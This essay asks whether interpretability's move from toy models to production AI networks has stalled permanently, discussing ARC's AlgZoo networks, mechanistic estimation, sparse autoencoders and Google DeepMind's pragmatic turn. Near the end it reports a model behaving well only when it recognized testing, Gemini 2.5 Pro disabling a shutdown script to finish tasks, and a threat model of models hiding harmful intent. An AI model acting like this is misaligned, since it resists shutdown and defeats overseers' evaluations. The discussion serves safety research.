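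For toy models, the clearest case of a correction prompted by a language model is Olah and colleagues' work on interference weights, which started from patterns in a one-layer transformer. To show continuity, researchers would then have to work from the toy model back to the transformer. They could measure how often the transformer's features occur, alone and together, put those values into the toy model, and predict how strongly the features' directions overlap before measuring the overlap. They would then repeat this on a model with several layers, keeping the earlier corrections and adding only those needed to fix the new errors.

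Researchers could also use the toy model to predict how the tools go wrong. Prieto and colleagues' network of Wikipedia words has known features with realistic correlations, so researchers can see which words a sparse autoencoder merges, splits or misses. If the tool mishandled the same kinds of words in a production model, researchers could learn something about the large model from the small one. Otherwise, success on the small network would be a poor reason to trust the tool on Claude.

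## Where de-idealization has stalled, and whether the stall is permanent

Interpretability tools have reached production models, but the largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. If researchers have put in too little effort, or lack a method that somebody will eventually invent, the stall should pass, as the Galilean view predicts. But if a description of a network can't be both complete and simple enough for people to use, faster computers won't help, and Levins's argument for keeping several partial models applies.

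### The second-largest number

The 32-parameter network comes from AlgZoo, which ARC released in January 2026. The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest read a list of random numbers and have to give the position of the second-largest. For the list 0.4, 1.1, 0.7, the right answer is the third position. These are *recurrent* networks, which read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. The activations, h, start at zero, and each new number x changes them to

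h_new = ReLU(Rh + ux)

After the last number, the network computes Vh, which contains a score for each position, and outputs the position with the highest score. R, u and V contain all the weights.

The smallest of these networks has two activations and takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC designed a version by hand that never makes a mistake. Its weights are all 1 or −1, and multiplying them out gives final activations of ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The first position's score is the first activation minus the second, which is x₂ − x₁, and the second position's score is x₁ − x₂, so the smaller number always gets the higher score. The trained network does nearly the same thing and makes a mistake on about one list in 13,000.

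### Two standards of understanding

Anyone can measure such a network's accuracy by running it on random lists. ARC wants to derive the accuracy from the weights instead, because a good derivation has to capture why the network works. ARC calls the result a *mechanistic estimate* and judges it in two ways.

The easier test compares a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy with an estimate from sampling. The mechanistic estimate passes if it comes at least as close to the true accuracy with the same amount of computation. If the true accuracy is a, measuring it on N random lists typically gives an error of about √(a(1 − a)/N), which is 0.2 percentage points for an accuracy of 95.3% and 10,000 lists. Because a method could get one network right by luck, ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many noisy copies.

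*Surprise accounting* is stricter. It measures surprise in bits, so heads on a coin toss has one bit of surprise and a 1-in-2,048 outcome has 11. ARC adds up the surprise of everything it had to check in the weights, plus any surprise that remains in the network's accuracy after the explanation. It then compares the total with the amount of selection that training did. If training in effect picked the network from about a trillion equally likely candidates, that is 40 bits of selection. An explanation counts as full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection, because training can then account for any coincidence that remains.

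| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Neurons | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? | Best version built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | About 99.99% | Yes | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 4 | 98.5% | More or less | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 16 | 95.3% | No | 99%, with 22 neurons |

For the smallest network, the difference between the two scores is a₁x₁ − a₂x₂, where a₁ and a₂ are positive and their values depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four of the regions, knowing which of a₁ and a₂ is larger is enough to prove that the network always answers correctly. In the other two, a₁ and a₂ are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network goes wrong only when x₁ and x₂ are almost equal, in a sliver that covers 1/(2π × 2,048) of the possible inputs, or about 1 in 13,000. This agrees closely with the measured error rate.

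ARC checked the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four (14 bits), which of a₁ and a₂ was larger in four regions (4 bits), and the two near-equalities (11 bits each). The total is 40 bits. Training plausibly did about that much selection, since it had to make a₁ and a₂ almost equal.

Checking every region this way does not scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the total surprise soon exceeds the number of bits in the weights. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking each region separately. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that it amounts to full understanding.

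### Sixteen neurons

In the network with 432 parameters, ARC looked for individual neurons with a recognizable job. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it:

n₂ → ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄ → ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

For the list 0.4, 1.1, 0.7, the pair goes from (0, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.7) to (1.1, 0). The two values always add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number so far is negative. Neuron 7 compares this maximum with the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 make similar comparisons but each leave one earlier number out of the maximum.

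Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest. A network can therefore find the second-largest number by leaving out each number in turn. ARC built such a network by hand with 22 neurons, and it is more accurate than the trained network, which has only 16. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in its own design. Most of the 11 neurons ARC has not decoded have many strong connections. The formulas for the other five are approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons get more complicated.

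ARC therefore knows a good way to do the task without knowing how this network does it, much as biologists can learn from the Hawk-Dove game without knowing why a particular species shows restraint.

ARC published the network as a challenge, and some readers took it up. Keane, who commented on ARC's post, found that when the largest number comes first, the neurons that make comparisons switch off in a pattern that depends on its distance from the second-largest. Once we know which neurons are active at each step, we can replace the ReLUs and reduce the calculation to matrix multiplication. Keane was not sure that this met ARC's requirements. Turning this analysis into a mechanistic estimate would require deriving from the weights how often each pattern occurs and how often it leads to a wrong answer.

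In August 2026, Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, still described matching the accuracy of sampling as a target that can be "surprisingly difficult to achieve" (Hilton, 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*). This target is the easier of the two standards.

A missing method is a more likely explanation for this stall than a lack of effort, since ARC put substantial work into this one network and still failed. Lack of effort explains some of it, because Keane made progress with little more than spare time. Lack of computing power doesn't, because an ordinary laptop can run the network millions of times. ARC expects to need a largely automatic procedure that combines the search for features with the use of symmetries. If someone finds one that also works on networks of the same design trained from other random starting points, the stall was temporary.

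### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC's *Competing with sampling* states this hope as a conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*: for any type of network, there should be a procedure that estimates average outputs at least as well as sampling does in the same time. The procedure may use an explanation of the particular network, provided the explanation is not much longer than the network's list of weights. To stop the explanation from just stating the answer, ARC requires good estimates across many randomly chosen versions of the question.

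ARC illustrates the potential gain with a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. All three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the estimates.

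People can follow this example, but ARC doesn't expect to follow most explanations of real networks. An explanation only has to be usable by an algorithm, and ARC writes that it could be as large as the network and "as incomprehensible to a human".

This changes what ARC's success would show about Levins's tradeoff, because Levins argued from the limits of the human mind, which an algorithm doesn't share. If ARC succeeds, a complete and accurate account of a network will exist, as a Galilean would hope. But people who want to understand the network will still need something simpler, and may need different simplifications for different questions, so human understanding could remain stalled even after the calculation succeeds.

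ARC has made progress on untrained networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives a method for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers, when its weights are random. The method starts with the means and correlations of the inputs, calculates how each layer changes them, and reads off the mean at the end. For a network with n neurons per layer, it is about n times faster than sampling when n is large. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

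The gain is greater for rare events. An event with a probability of one in a million will probably never occur in 10,000 samples, but ARC's method sometimes estimates such probabilities to within 30% using a similar amount of compute. This matters for safety because a dangerous behaviour could be too rare for testing to find.

The method depends on the weights being random. Training creates complicated correlations that the method leaves out, and ARC has not yet worked out how to tell an algorithm which of these to keep. Depth is another difficulty. AIcrowd, which runs machine-learning contests, organized one with ARC in 2026 on networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. jamesrahenry, a contestant who wrote about the first phase, reports that clever sampling beat pure formulas. One team replaced every approximation in the standard formulas with its true value and found that even this ideal version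 would have placed only about fifth, which suggests that the method itself is limited, rather than that it was used carelessly.

However, jamesrahenry also found that formulas remain competitive up to about 24 layers when each layer has 64 neurons, and beyond 48 layers when each has 1,024. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the next phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, where formulas should have had the advantage.

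Nearly all the late write-ups from the contest's first phase disclosed that AI agents had run most of the experiments, and one entrant submitted an 82-page report without ever opening a code editor. The contest's random networks are a different problem from AlgZoo, but the same agents could work on AlgZoo. As agents make such work easier, lack of effort becomes a less plausible explanation for the stall. If large teams of AI agents try to explain the 432-parameter network and fail, we should suspect the method or the goal.

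### Every pair of features

Computing power is an obstacle in production models. To explain how a whole language model works, rather than how it handles one prompt, researchers need to know which connections between its features are real and which are interference weights. Olah and colleagues give two principled ways to tell them apart. Researchers could give every feature its own dimension in an enlarged copy of the network, retrain the connections, and see which ones remain. Or they could remove each connection in turn and measure whether the network's predictions get worse.

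Both become impractical because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. With 30 million features, there are 900 trillion ordered pairs. Storing a single grid of connections at two bytes per entry would take 1.8 million gigabytes. Removing connections one at a time avoids the storage problem, but at a million tests per second it would take about 29 years, and each test requires running the network on a lot of text. Olah and colleagues worry that they will eventually need billions of features. With one billion, the same tests would take more than 30,000 years.

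Olah and colleagues therefore looked for easier-to-compute signs that a connection is real, such as its size, its average effect or how often it has an effect. They tested these on a toy model, where they could compute the right answer. The results were much more promising when they judged each sign by how much of the network's performance the selected connections preserved, rather than by how many real connections it found. Missing a thousand unimportant connections may matter less than missing one important one.

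This stall looks temporary, at least in part. To find out whether an easily computed sign works on a production model, researchers could run the compute-intensive test on a few thousand random pairs, along with some that the sign ranks highly, instead of on all 900 trillion. If the sign and the test agree, the quadratic growth in the number of pairs will no longer be a serious obstacle. If they disagree on important connections, researchers will need a new method.

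Even if testing each pair of features took little compute, there would be too many real connections for anyone to read. If only one pair in a million had a real connection, a model with 30 million features would have 900 million of them. A person would have to group them or select the ones that matter for a given question.

It's also unclear whether researchers should remove interference weights once they can identify them. These weights affect the network, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that the weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. They think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when checking whether a model is aligned with human intentions, but they aren't fully convinced. Researchers who want to predict strange failures have to include these weights.

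A description that sets all interference weights to zero is false, but researchers might knowingly keep it because it makes the intended computation easier to see, and use the full set of weights to study failures. They would still have reason to keep both descriptions if they had better computers. This pairing is one of the field's more convincing candidates for multiple-models idealization, although so far it is only a plan.

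Attention leads to the same squared cost. An attention head decides how much one position in a text should draw on another by combining the activations at both. If we write each set of activations as a sum of features, the strength of attention, before the head compares it with other positions, is

Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢ · Mdⱼ)

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is at the position that receives the information, gⱼ is how active feature j is at the position that supplies it, dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' directions, and M is a matrix of the head's weights. Each term involves a pair of features, so 300 active features at each position give 90,000 terms, which a computer can handle easily. But over all possible texts, any of the 900 trillion pairs could matter.

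Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs hold the attention patterns fixed, so they can trace information that a head moved but don't explain why the head attended to that position. The weight-based method of Bushnaq and colleagues divides up attention weights, but Cao and colleagues' version for larger models handled only one weight matrix in each model, and a head's choice of position depends on two. Researchers have a possible approach to attention that they haven't yet tried at full scale, so a permanent tradeoff is not the most natural explanation for the stall.

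### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The features themselves are incomplete. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variation in its activations unexplained. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says that the error of such methods "shows no signs of going away".

One possible cause is that the lists of features are too short. Google DeepMind notes that larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones leave in the error, so at least part of the error contains things that matter. More computing power should reduce this part. Another possible cause is that some of what a network represents does not consist of rarely active directions. Longer lists might then approximate it, as many short straight lines approximate a circle, without ever describing it well.

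We could distinguish these explanations by making the list steadily longer while keeping the number of active features fixed. If the error keeps falling towards zero and the new features make sense to people, the lists were too short. If it levels off, or falls only because the autoencoder splits old features into finer ones, the assumption about directions needs correcting.

A smaller error also wouldn't show which list is right, because of feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues found a stable number of pieces when they divided up weights, which is evidence that this problem comes partly from the method. To show that it comes *only* from the method, researchers would have to find the same pieces in repeated runs and on larger models. The case for pluralism would be stronger if several good methods each consistently produced a different list, and each list was better for a different task.

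Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and came to doubt the usual measure of progress, the tradeoff between reconstruction error and the number of active features. They had improved this tradeoff but could not say how small the error had to be for a given use. They learned more by trying the features on practical problems. They expected a classifier built from a few understandable features to remain reliable on unfamiliar kinds of data, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also did worse than hoped at making models forget information, but they were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether a model has information about a person.

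A Galilean can regard these mixed results as the product of an unfinished correction. But a tool that is good for discovery and poor for classification is what pluralists would expect, and the standard Google DeepMind now recommends, usefulness for a chosen task, is closer to the pluralists' own.

### Giving up on completeness

Google DeepMind's team announced in the same document that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had changed course some months earlier. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, says the new hope is to identify 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, and to rely on other safety techniques for the rest.

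The team gives several reasons besides the error of sparse autoencoders. When researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate and hide the effect. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many steps, so their behaviour is much harder to trace than the prediction of one word. Models designed to be easy to understand show no sign of becoming efficient enough to compete with ordinary ones.

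The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, but the model often behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They got the best direction by comparing activations for just one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

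In another case, Google DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of problems. They could tell from its written reasoning, without looking inside the network, that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

These cases show that researchers can solve some safety problems with very partial knowledge, but not that fuller knowledge is impossible. The team says it can't rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time. Much of its argument depends on short timelines, since it wants research to produce useful results within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility of artificial general intelligence within two to five. Someone could accept all of this and still expect a complete account of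 a language model within fifty years.

The new approach is not clearly multiple-models idealization either. The Google DeepMind team uses the simplest method that solves a problem, but would welcome a complicated method from ambitious research if it verifiably worked. A committed pluralist would keep the simple models even then, whereas the team seems to use them as substitutes for something better that isn't available.

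In a footnote, the team comes closer to claiming that the limits are permanent. Their overall interpretation is that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the most important features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Almost all the successes so far concern the legible part. If this is right, each further step towards completeness will take more work and explain less. The undecoded neurons in the 432-parameter network could be a miniature version of the messy part, or they could follow a neat design that nobody has recognized. Successfully explaining that network would show which is true, and would provide evidence with little effort about a dispute that would take a great deal of work to settle on a language model.

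The team also changed its attitude to toy models. It advises researchers to start in settings that resemble future AI systems in important ways, and it doesn't count toy models or very small language models among them because their quirks may not carry over. Projects on these models can still be valuable, but the team wants stronger justification for them. This is a reason to abandon toy models rather than correct them or keep them permanently.

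### Continuing anyway

The best case for ambitious work is that partial methods may fail when they are most needed. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's new executive director estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. A highly capable model might behave well only because it expects punishment otherwise, and people might be unable to recognize its harmful actions. Knowing why the model behaves well in training could help researchers predict when it would stop. Many partial methods could fail together, so a different approach is valuable even if it is unlikely to work.

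*Returning to ARC* divides the plan into two bets. The first, which the director considers very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists generally assume of the regularities they find. The riskier bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians discover and explain patterns by hand, but training discovers patterns in networks through an enormous automatic search, so researchers would need a comparable search for explanations. The director thinks this is less than 50% likely to work, and puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

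These bets correspond to different kinds of stall. If some network behaviour had no explanation shorter than a list of its cases, no method could complete the account. If explanations exist but take vastly more computation to find than training does, the obstacle is practical, as it was for quantum chemists, but it might never go away, because each new generation of models would also be larger.

Researchers could test whether the stall is permanent by training AlgZoo networks of gradually increasing size and comparing, at each size, the computation needed to train the network with the computation needed to find an explanation that matches sampling. ARC's hope requires the two to grow at similar rates. There are too few successes to compare the growth rates yet, since ARC has matched sampling on only the two smallest AlgZoo networks it analyzed, and its analysis of them was partly manual.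 *Returning to ARC* predicts that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which is unusually soon for a question that Levins and his critics argued about for decades.
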